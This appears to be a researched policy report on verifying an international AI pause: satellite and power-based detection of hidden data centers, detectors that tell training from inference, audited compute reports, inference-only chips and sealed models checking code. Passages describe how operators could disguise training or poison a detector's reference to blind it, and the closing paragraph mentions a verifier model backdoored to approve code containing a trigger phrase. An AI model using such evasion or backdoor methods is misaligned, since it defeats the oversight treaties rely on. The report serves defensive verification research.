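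Searching a whole country requires a classifier. Software cuts satellite images into tiles, and a narrow model gives each tile a probability that it contains a data center. *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (2020) describes a more general system that sorted images into 63 types of object and facility with 83% accuracy, and reached at least 95% on 15 of the types. A government could afford the images. At the lowest commercial price that the Federation of American Scientists gives, $15 per square kilometre, one pass over a million square kilometres would cost $15 million.

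For data centers, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one test of a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The perfect score on large sites is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate and the number of large sites in the test. A classifier that found twenty out of twenty, for example, could still miss 14% in the long run. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

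They also give a physical reason for a limit near 10 MW. Cooling equipment stops looking unusual as sites shrink. A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. The table combines their description with the time each site would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, the training limit Scher and colleagues propose. The times assume 16-bit arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time.

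| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer sees outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; everything fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months |

Satellites therefore can't enforce that limit by themselves. A site just too small for Clymer's classifier to detect could break the limit within three days, and the 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored would be far too few to see from orbit. Satellite images are more useful for checking the chip records, because they make it hard to gather a very large number of missing chips in one place.

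### Heat, sound and electricity

Nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat, which thermal cameras can detect. In December 2025, the British satellite company SatVu published a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a working data center in Texas (SatVu, 2025). Its cooling systems and substations are visible. The image can show that the building is in use, but a bitcoin-mining company owns the site, and heat alone doesn't distinguish mining chips from AI chips. One image also can't establish how often thermal imaging would detect a data center.

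Electricity records have a similar problem. A data center draws almost the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. An anomaly detector could flag customers whose hourly consumption stays nearly flat. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories also draw steady power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten judge power monitoring by counting such lookalikes rather than by testing a detector. Power monitoring also requires the utility's cooperation, and a covert site with its own generator would not appear in the utility's records.

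A determined state might try to hide a data center's heat in the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 75 to 100 steel pods on the seabed, which would give off up to 200 MW. Natural variation would mask surface warming of up to 0.3 °C. They calculate that if the cluster is 100 metres wide and the heat mixes through 10 metres of water, a current of only 0.17 metres per second would keep the warming within that limit, and most coastal currents are faster.

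Transformers in submerged data center pods would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and an underwater microphone might detect the hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A microphone that close would usually be inside the owner's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

Construction of a site that needs submarine power cables would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay power cables. Narrow models can already pick out ships in radar images, and software can compare them with the ships' own position signals to find any that have switched their transponders off. Governments use this method to enforce sanctions and fishing rules. It would miss a cable that a state laid before monitoring began, but hardware repairs might still reveal the site. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had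 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common repairs require someone to handle the hardware.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would do better to hide chips in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where staff could enter without attracting attention and the chips could arrive in normal deliveries. This matters for classifiers trained on images of openly declared data centers, because those images include few buildings designed to look like something else. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

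### Why good detectors produce mostly false leads

Covert sites are rare, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false leads than real ones. Suppose a country has 10,000 candidate buildings, 5 of which are covert sites, and a detector flags 90% of the covert sites but also wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. On average, it flags 4.5 covert sites and about 100 other buildings, so only about one lead in 23 is real.

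If inspectors add a second detector with the same accuracy that relies on different evidence, such as power records instead of images, the result depends on how they combine the two and on whether the detectors' errors are independent.

| Inspectors visit a building if | Covert sites visited, out of 5 | False leads |
|---|---|---|
| The image detector flags it | 4.5 | 100 |
| Both detectors flag it, with independent errors | 4.05 | 1 |
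| Both flag it, but half the image detector's false alarms always fool the power detector too | 4.05 | 50 |
| Either detector flags it, with independent errors | 4.95 | 199 |

If the two detectors' errors are independent, requiring both signals removes almost all the wasted visits and loses fewer than 0.5 covert sites on average. But real errors will overlap. A bitcoin mine has industrial cooling and a flat power load, so it could easily trigger both detectors. Errors in customs records or an employee's tip would be more independent, because they have little to do with what the building looks like.

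Concealment changes the best strategy. If owners hide their sites so well that each detector finds only 30% of them, inspectors who visit only when both detectors flag a site would find an average of 0.45 sites out of 5. Inspectors who visit when either detector flags a site would find about 2.6, but would also make 199 fruitless visits. For a violation this serious, a government with enough inspectors should probably accept the extra visits.

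Small sites are much harder to find because far more buildings could hold one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit every one without AI. A 0.1 MW site resembles a mid-size commercial electricity customer, and there are millions of those. Among a million candidates, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would produce 10,000 false leads, or 100 if two independent detectors, each with that rate, had to agree.

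None of the detectors needs autonomy, since each one only scores a building, a shipment or a document. Investigators may be tempted to use a general agent afterwards, when they have to trace a suspicious company through registers in five countries. They can do that themselves for 100 leads, but hardly for 10,000, so lower false alarm rates also reduce the need for general agents.

### AI 2040: Plan A

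*AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, relies on the same kind of search for hidden chips. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development rather than halt it, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes how both governments order chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends auditors to check the other. They trace existing chips through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC, then move them to licensed data centers that the other side may inspect. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, says that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers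 that countries could declare.

Kokotajlo expects the initial verification hardware to cost single-digit billions of dollars and to add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Intelligence work and inspections to find the remaining chips would cost extra.

A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's estimate of how much AI compute could stay hidden. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and both sides were competent, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% left over from the headline figure is therefore close to the pessimistic end of that range. The project's team disagreed about this part of the plan and says it remains substantially uncertain.

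Even a small percentage of the world's chips could be a large number. At the time of that discussion, the project's median estimate was that a secret effort would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. This implies a world stock of more than 100 million by the time of the deal, over five times today's. If the hidden chips could work together at half their capacity, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in under half an hour.

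The project nevertheless argues that a covert programme would fall behind because the declared programmes would have far more compute. In the *Additional research for Plan A* discussion, one author explains that algorithms leak to a covert programme but compute does not, so the plan lets declared compute grow while heavily limiting algorithmic progress. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that a programme with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

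This reassurance only partly carries over to a halt. In Plan A the declared developers keep advancing, so they stay ahead of anyone who cheats. In a halt they stop advancing, and a covert project of any size eventually passes them. A halt would still have the decade, but only if it started early. A reply in the same discussion warns that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has largely automated coding, and the scenario starts a year before that point. Since AI already writes over 90% of the code at one leading company, a halt that began now might not have a decade.

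### The objection from efficient algorithms

Some critics think Plan A pays too much attention to big data centers. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, argues that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Finding 98.5% of the chips would then achieve little, because the rest would be enough to build it. The reader wants security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. Plan A instead requires companies to publish their research, which would help a covert project as well as outside safety researchers.

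One reply is that the objection is overstated, since Plan A includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. An author adds that gagging researchers would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety claims. The same author is open to stricter rules if there is political will for them, and says that Plan S, a tougher alternative included in the scenario, might be better than Plan A.

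These replies defend the plan's openness more convincingly than its chip search. They accept that the search protects people only while dangerous systems need more compute than a cheat can hide, and nobody knows how long that will last. Another reader, who works for an organisation that helped with the scenario, would restrict the supply of compute, which would also slow improvements in algorithms. That would leave fewer chips to find, but each hidden chip would be a larger share of the total.

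A sufficiently efficient algorithm might not need hidden AI chips. Plan A mainly regulates specialised chips like the H100, which costs about $40,000, and leaves phones and laptops alone. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that combining hundreds of small chips to replace one H100 is uneconomic because of delays between them and limits on memory. However, Koopmanschap and Barten warn that better hardware, and training methods that need less communication between chips, could move forbidden work onto consumer graphics cards, which their own proposal does not track.

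## Checking what declared chips are used for

After inspectors find and count a country's AI chips, they still have to learn what the chips are used for. A data center that serves chatbots can start training a new model without any visible change to the building. Workload verification means checking from outside how the chips are being used, without relying on the operator's word. Under a capability freeze, the main task is to tell training from inference.

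### Why training and inference leave different traces

Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chip runs a batch of examples through the model. In the backward pass, it calculates how each weight should change. In the optimizer update, it writes the new weights to memory. Inference needs only forward passes. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) describe the update as the most recognisable part of training. They expect memory speed, rather than arithmetic, to limit the update, so the chip's power draw should dip briefly.

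AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes two phases of inference. The chip first processes the whole prompt in one pass (prefill), which keeps its arithmetic units fully busy. It then generates the answer one piece at a time (decode), and the arithmetic units are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory.

Large training runs also produce a regular pattern in power use and network traffic. Thousands of chips each process part of a batch, then exchange results so that they all hold the same weights. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* explains that many chips briefly go idle while they wait for the slowest. The building's power draw therefore rises and falls about once a second, and the chips exchange a burst of network traffic in each cycle. Inference requests arrive and finish at different times, so they don't produce this regular pattern.

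Training also uses memory differently, because it stores extra values for each weight. Chips report their own memory use, power and temperature. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used such readings to identify training with 98.2% accuracy on nine models of GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. But the operator controls the software that collects the readings and could forge them.

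Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that problem by clamping their own current probe around a GPU's supply cable. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

Both teams used labelled examples of permitted and forbidden work, and both classifiers did worse when the operator disguised training in a way the examples did not cover. Against the hardest disguise, Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43%. Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to between 48% and 88%, then recovered to at least 98% when they added a rule to detect the dip during the update.

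### A detector fitted only to permitted work

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the operator declares every kind of work the chip will do, and the detector flags anything that doesn't resemble those kinds, so nobody has to anticipate how a cheat might disguise training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200 while it trained or ran a small language model, did other calculations, or sat idle. The declared uses were prefill, decode and idling. Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and reduced each window to 25 numbers that describe the shape of the signal but not its overall strength.

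The detector is an isolation forest, which measures how easy it is to separate one window from the rest. To build a tree, the program picks one of the 25 numbers at random, splits the permitted windows at a random value, and keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way. An unusual window has fewer close neighbours than an ordinary one, so it takes fewer splits to isolate. The program averages the number of splits over 500 trees and gives higher scores to windows that need fewer.

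Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of windows from a separate set of permitted recordings scored above it. The monitor then scores a new window every second and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor caught all of them. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, and in the others it came on after a median of 3 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

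The monitor is a very narrow AI system. It has no language ability, takes no actions, and returns one score for each window. It also can't tell whether undeclared work is AI training. When the chip ran undeclared calculations unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

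The experiment was much simpler than a working data center. It used one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models. The disguises did not adapt to the detector, and they did not include the one that had worked best against earlier classifiers. The scores were also close together, with permitted windows between 0.39 and 0.68 and nearly everything else between 0.66 and 0.71. A commercial operator runs many models under changing loads, and inspectors would have to record them all. They would also need recordings from several sessions, because with a short reference from a single day, the detector wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

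But classifiers trained elsewhere can also fail on unfamiliar work. Kimpson tested two that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labeled every window of permitted prefill as training, and the other detected none of the best-hidden training.

### How a bad reference blinds the detector

Inspectors have to record the reference on the operator's own chips, which gives a dishonest operator a chance to spoil it. Inspectors would easily notice some flaws in the reference. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

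Secret training in the reference has the opposite effect. The threshold is the score that only the top 5% of the second set of recordings exceed. If about 5% of those recordings are secretly training, they produce the highest scores and raise the threshold to their level. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 permitted ones reduced detection of the best-hidden training to zero. The higher threshold also causes fewer false alarms on permitted work, which makes the monitor look better even though it detects less.

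Training can also contaminate the recordings the program uses to build the trees. Later training windows then have close neighbours, so they take many cuts to isolate and get ordinary scores. In Kimpson's test, a 7% share of training in those recordings was enough to hide a separate run of full training.

Honest inspectors could accidentally set the monitor's threshold too high. Kimpson built the trees from decode alone but set the threshold using both decode and idling. This raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes while raising no alarms on declared work.

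A useful test of the monitor has to resemble what a cheat would do, so inspectors need examples of disguised training, even though the detector works without them. Testing with undisguised training would have exposed the accidental error, since the blinded monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training, but not the 18 added windows. With those windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but missed disguised training. Inspectors also have to be present when the reference is recorded and make sure that the operator can't train during the recording.

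### From one chip to 100,000

If 100,000 chips each had a monitor with Kimpson's alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 11,400 alarms an hour from a site that was obeying the rules.

That number could be far off, because it rests on one alarm. If false alarms come at random, one alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate per chip anywhere from one in two weeks to one in about 95 minutes, or between 290 and 63,000 an hour for the whole site. The alarm also came while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson's monitor covered less than half an hour of declared inference without an alarm, which rules out only rates above about six alarms an hour per chip. Getting a better estimate would not take long. If 100 chips ran declared work for 11 days without an alarm, the rate would probably be below one per chip per year, though that could still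 mean 11 alarms an hour across the site.

Large training runs use many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms. For example, they could divide the site into 1,000 groups of 100 chips and respond only when several chips in a group have active alarms at the same time. In the table, each false alarm is assumed to last ten seconds and to occur independently of those on other chips.

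| Chips in a group that must be in alarm together | False group alarms across the site |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11,400 an hour |
| 2 | 340 an hour |
| 3 | 5 an hour |
| 4 | One every 18 hours |
| 5 | One every 100 days |

The improvement depends almost entirely on the chips' false alarms being independent, which nobody has measured. A software update or a cooling fault could affect every chip in a group. If shared causes set off each group once a week, the site would have about six group alarms an hour, however many chips had to agree. In Kimpson's data, the few inference windows that the detector wrongly flagged were all the first windows of their runs, so restarting a hall full of servers might set off many monitors at once.

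Requiring agreement also makes small violations harder to detect, especially if spread thinly across the groups. Inspectors could partly compensate by counting alarms across the whole site. On the same assumptions, about 32 chips would be giving false alarms at any moment, so several hundred more would stand out.

Another option is to put one power meter on the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests this on simulated readings. Its program looks for the power fluctuation that training produces roughly once a second and tracks it as it drifts, using a sonar method that finds the most plausible continuous path through a noisy record. With at least two readings a second, the program detected undisguised training in at least 96% of five-minute windows, at a 1% false alarm rate.

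Only an extreme form of one of the eight disguises worked, and it hid up to 73% of the windows. The program still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, getting the same result with that disguise took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute. If the 0.1% rate held for each day of monitoring, 1,000 data centers would produce about one false alarm a day, which human inspectors could handle.

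But one meter can reveal only large violations. In the simulation, a single job used 90% of the power. The permitted background included several smaller training and fine-tuning runs, so the program is meant not to flag runs of that size. Other loads with a regular cycle can also trigger it. Since power swings are a nuisance for data centers, honest operators have reasons to smooth them out.

### Adding up the work and repeating samples of it

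Inspectors would struggle to detect hidden computing by estimating the total from electricity use and subtracting the declared work, because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100s that, in the worst case, inspectors with a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 41%.

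Adding the tightest restrictions considered, including letting inspectors repeat the declared work under the same conditions, lowered the limit to 5.9%. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5.9% of peak capacity would still be enough to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two days.

Inspectors can also check a declaration by repeating some of the work. The operator logs each job with its code, model and data. A network tap, a device on the cables between chips, records some of the traffic. Inspectors pick a piece of a job at random, run it again on a small trusted cluster that both sides have secured, and compare the result with the recording. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* describes taps that switch between links so that the operator can't predict which one inspectors will sample. The commenter suggests verifying inference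 first and training later.

The number of samples inspectors need does not depend on the size of the site. If a fraction *f* of the recorded work differs from the declaration, the chance that *n* random samples all miss it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1% false work, 300 samples leave a 5% chance of missing it. With 0.1%, inspectors need about 3,000 samples for the same chance. The formula assumes that the taps cover every link and that a repeated calculation reliably matches the original. The second assumption can fail because the same model can give slightly different outputs when it processes the same request in a different batch.

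Re-computation needs hardly any AI, because ordinary software can rerun a calculation and compare the numbers. A match shows that the declared code ran, but someone still has to judge whether that code was allowed.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines these tools with several that involve people, for a total of six layers. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The layers are designed for activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

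| Layer | What it would provide | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed logs of what each chip ran | Chips may contain flaws or come from untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Traffic to compare with declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | A check that declared work accounts for all activity | Probably needs separate trusted clusters |
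| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many staff know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted communications | Hard for other countries to check |

The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May of just over 100 researchers and engineers to work on re-computation, analog sensors and related methods.

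Chip security may be closest to practical use. Some current chips can issue a signed statement of which software they have loaded, which could help confirm that a site is running an approved model. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this kind of check on inference as near-term because the hardware exists but AI providers don't offer the feature through the interfaces their customers use. Adding it to those interfaces is mostly a business decision.

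Inspectors could not use any of the power detectors to enforce the withdrawal of agents, because agents and fixed pipelines both produce prefill and decode. Inspectors would need to see the requests, or at least logs of them.

### Audited reports of compute use

AI companies already keep much of the information that inspectors would want. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project proposes that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers. Outside auditors would have to check that the computing they can see matches the report, and that the companies are doing no other computing.

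*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how a company would produce the report. The company logs every job with the responsible person, the chips, the time, and the code or model involved. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide whether each job helps make AI more capable. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as harmless. In the paper's example of a company under no restrictions, 64% of compute goes to improving capabilities and 19% to serving customers.

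A fixed pipeline could do the AI part of this work by checking one job record at a time and sending doubtful cases to a person. Deciding what a research project is for takes much more general understanding than reading a current trace, but it doesn't require autonomy.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat, though this figure does not come from a trial. That might be tolerable in a slowdown, where the aim is to cut capabilities research from most of a company's compute to a fifth, but it is much too large for a strict halt. At a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in under ten hours at half capacity.

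AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests enforcing a temporary pause with a simpler rule that requires companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. Auditors would no longer have to decide whether a research project was harmless, but they would have to check that the customers were real and that the company was not using their requests for its own research.

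The least technical option is to station inspectors inside the companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes American and Chinese inspectors with read-only access to work logs, code and the monitoring systems that companies already run. This could begin soon, but it would reveal a lot to rivals about how each company works.

### Chips that can't train

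Governments could remove the ability to train models instead of monitoring for training. Under the proposed ten-year "hardwired pause", manufacturers would stop making chips that can be used for training and make inference-only chips instead. Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict certain operations that training requires, and that manufacturers could also limit them to approved models. He and two co-authors add in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that operators would phase out the old chips as production of the new ones grew.

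The most restrictive design builds the model into the chip. The Canadian company Taalas etches the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, into its HC1 chip. Taalas says the chip runs at about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each user, 74 times as fast as an H200, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. The HC1 also has some rewritable memory for add-on weights that adjust the model's behaviour, so the model isn't completely fixed.

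AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. Analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* doubted that many businesses would want a chip that becomes obsolete along with its model. A halt would remove much of that objection, because no new frontier models would replace the old ones. Model size is a harder problem, because Taalas's HC1 chip holds only 8 billion weights. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips.

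Scher and Thiergart warn that buyers could easily repurpose some chips sold for inference to do training, and cite a case in which someone did this with an Amazon chip. They rate making inference-only chips as moderately feasible, with one to four years of further work. Replacing the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would cost about $800 billion if each new chip cost as much as an H100, though operators would have to replace many of them during a ten-year pause anyway.

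Monitoring existing chips should be much cheaper. Kokotajlo estimated that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, but none of the experiments included a price for a complete system. Gargiulo and Kulp say their method needs physical access and probably a permanent inspection presence. Data handling would add to the cost. Kimpson's probe produced about 0.4 megabytes a second, which would be 40 gigabytes a second for 100,000 chips, so a small computer near each group of chips would have to do most of the processing. Cheaper probes might be good enough, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the number of readings by a factor of 256.

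Until the old chips are gone, a halt would depend on such monitoring. Fithian, who also co-wrote the hardwired pause proposal, acknowledges that the tools are still being developed but expects the scale of frontier training to help. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which gives inspectors a long time to notice. They would have far less time to enforce the limit of 10^24 FLOP, because 100,000 H100s at half capacity could reach it in under six hours.

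## Inspecting research and sharing evidence without giving away secrets

Monitors on chips and power cables can reveal a large training run, but they can easily miss research that reduces the compute needed for the next one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP, to work out about half of those methods. Eight H100s are half the number that the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Running at half capacity, they would perform 10^21 FLOP in about three days. The draft restricts such research because it could keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year.

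Many ideas work on a few chips but fail on thousands, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need a larger cluster, and large clusters should be monitored during a halt. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of training runs on those clusters and flag methods that nobody used before the halt. A covert group could still invent a method on a few hidden chips, but it would need a covert data center to make full use of it.

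### How inspectors could check limits on research

Scher lists 28 methods, from search warrants to lie detectors, and leaves open which research a treaty should ban. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to reach most of them with offers of protection and money. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

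If each member of a secret project had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, a project of 50 people would have a 64% chance of exposure, but a team of five would have only a 10% chance. AI that can do research lets smaller teams achieve more. Scher warns that once AI can do all the work, a covert project needs only compute, not human experts. Interviews and informants would then lose much of their value.

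For companies that declare themselves, Scher prefers automated checks that involve a human reviewer only when something looks wrong. Bounded systems could run most of these checks.

| Evidence | Task for AI | Simplest suitable system | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Flag restricted topics | Narrow classifier | Deciding whether a paper breaks the rules |
| Research plans, filed in advance | Separate routine plans from doubtful ones | Narrow classifier | Approving or refusing the doubtful ones |
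| Files from a search, in several languages | Translate, sort and summarise | Fixed pipeline | Obtaining the warrant, questioning staff |
| Code and experiment logs | Compare the work with what the company declared | Fixed pipeline | Investigating mismatches |
| Requests to existing models | Detect use for restricted research | Narrow classifier | Confirming that the company screens every request |

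Many AI companies already screen requests for forbidden uses. Scher expects it would be easy to add AI research to the list, but very hard to prove to a foreign inspector that nothing bypasses the screening.

Classifiers trained on past research would be good at recognising similar research. But a really new training method might look quite different, and inspectors most need to find those methods. A general model has a better chance of finding them because it can compare unfamiliar code with a written description of what the rules allow.

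The law itself would discourage a lot of research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold efficiency gain that used to take one year would take 10 to 100. But if research has the diminishing returns that Gan assumes for compute, where four times the input only doubles the speed, the same gain would take about 3 to 10 years, which is too fast for a halt that might last decades.

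### Comparing code with a declaration

The closest thing to a test of this job is *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of mismatches between what scientific papers describe and what their code does. The best models detected only 46.7% of the real mismatches.

*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raised detection of mismatches between papers and code to 80% by checking in both directions. The system first extracts claims from the paper, such as the learning rate or the training data, and looks for each one in the code. It then picks out the important steps in the code and looks for them in the paper. If a mismatch might come from a vague description, the system rereads the paper for more detail and checks the code again, usually no more than twice. Filters remove trivial differences, such as undocumented setup scripts.

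Starting from the code is particularly useful for inspections because a company with something to hide would leave it out of its declaration, and checking only the declared items would never reveal it. Such omissions are the hardest kind of mismatch for a single model to detect, and checking in both directions raised their detection rate by an average of 28.5 percentage points.

With GPT-5.4, the percentages correspond to 74 of 92 known mismatches found and 5 false reports. In a separate test on 20 recent papers, the system reported 45 valid mismatches and 3 invalid ones, or 2.4 reports per paper. At that rate, it would produce 2,400 reports for a company with 1,000 projects. Nearly all would be real mismatches, but hardly any would be violations, because researchers often leave things out for innocent reasons. The test contained no code designed to deceive a reviewer, so the system would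 probably miss more than one in five mismatches that someone had tried to hide. Liu and colleagues want people to make the final judgment.

The system is closer to a fixed pipeline, although its parts are called agents. The stages run in a set order, and within a stage the model mainly chooses which files to search. The model can also search the web, which an inspector would have to disable. With read-only files and no network connection, this would be a bounded system around a general model.

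### A sealed model as go-between

Few companies would let a rival country's inspectors read their code. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose that a model read it instead. The two sides agree on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs, and the system keeps nothing it reads. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data insecurely. The model gets access to the business's code and database, and the regulator receives only "YES" or "NO".

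To check a research limit, a model could take in a project's complete code and logs along with its declaration. It could be allowed to answer only "matches", "does not match" or "cannot tell". Ordinary software would block any other output, so the model could not pass on a line of secret code even if it produced one.

Parts of this already exist. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations on secure hardware with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype that answers questions about private documents. Secure hardware was not enough, because the model could still reveal sensitive material in its answers. They therefore trained the model to resist attempts to extract secrets and added a monitor that rewrites risky answers. These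 changes made leakage negligible and lowered the model's scores on other tasks by less than six percentage points.

A fixed list of verdicts avoids most of that leakage, but it doesn't give inspectors the reasons for a verdict. Scher's example of a useful finding is that some code "implements a novel training algorithm", and a competitor could learn something from that alone.

Cryptography could in principle replace the sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explores how an AI could prove such claims to a checker that does far less work than the original computation. According to Duddu and He, running a large model under cryptographic protection currently takes hundreds of seconds per token, which is much too slow for reading a company's code.

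### Whose hardware, and whose model

Most designs rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that outside software can't read or change. To show what is running inside, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key. The signature also covers a random number that the inspector just sent, so the operator can't replay an old answer.

Everyone then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Duddu and He assume this trust, which is reasonable for two hospitals but hardly for the United States and China. They also leave out attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Scher and Thiergart consider secure evaluation nearly solved in theory, at least for basic tests, but warn that existing hardware may not be secure enough for an international agreement.

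Even perfect hardware would show only that the agreed model is running. Whoever trained that model could have taught it to approve any code that contains a certain phrase. Both sides can examine an open-weight model, but nobody can currently rule out such a backdoor by studying its billions of weights.

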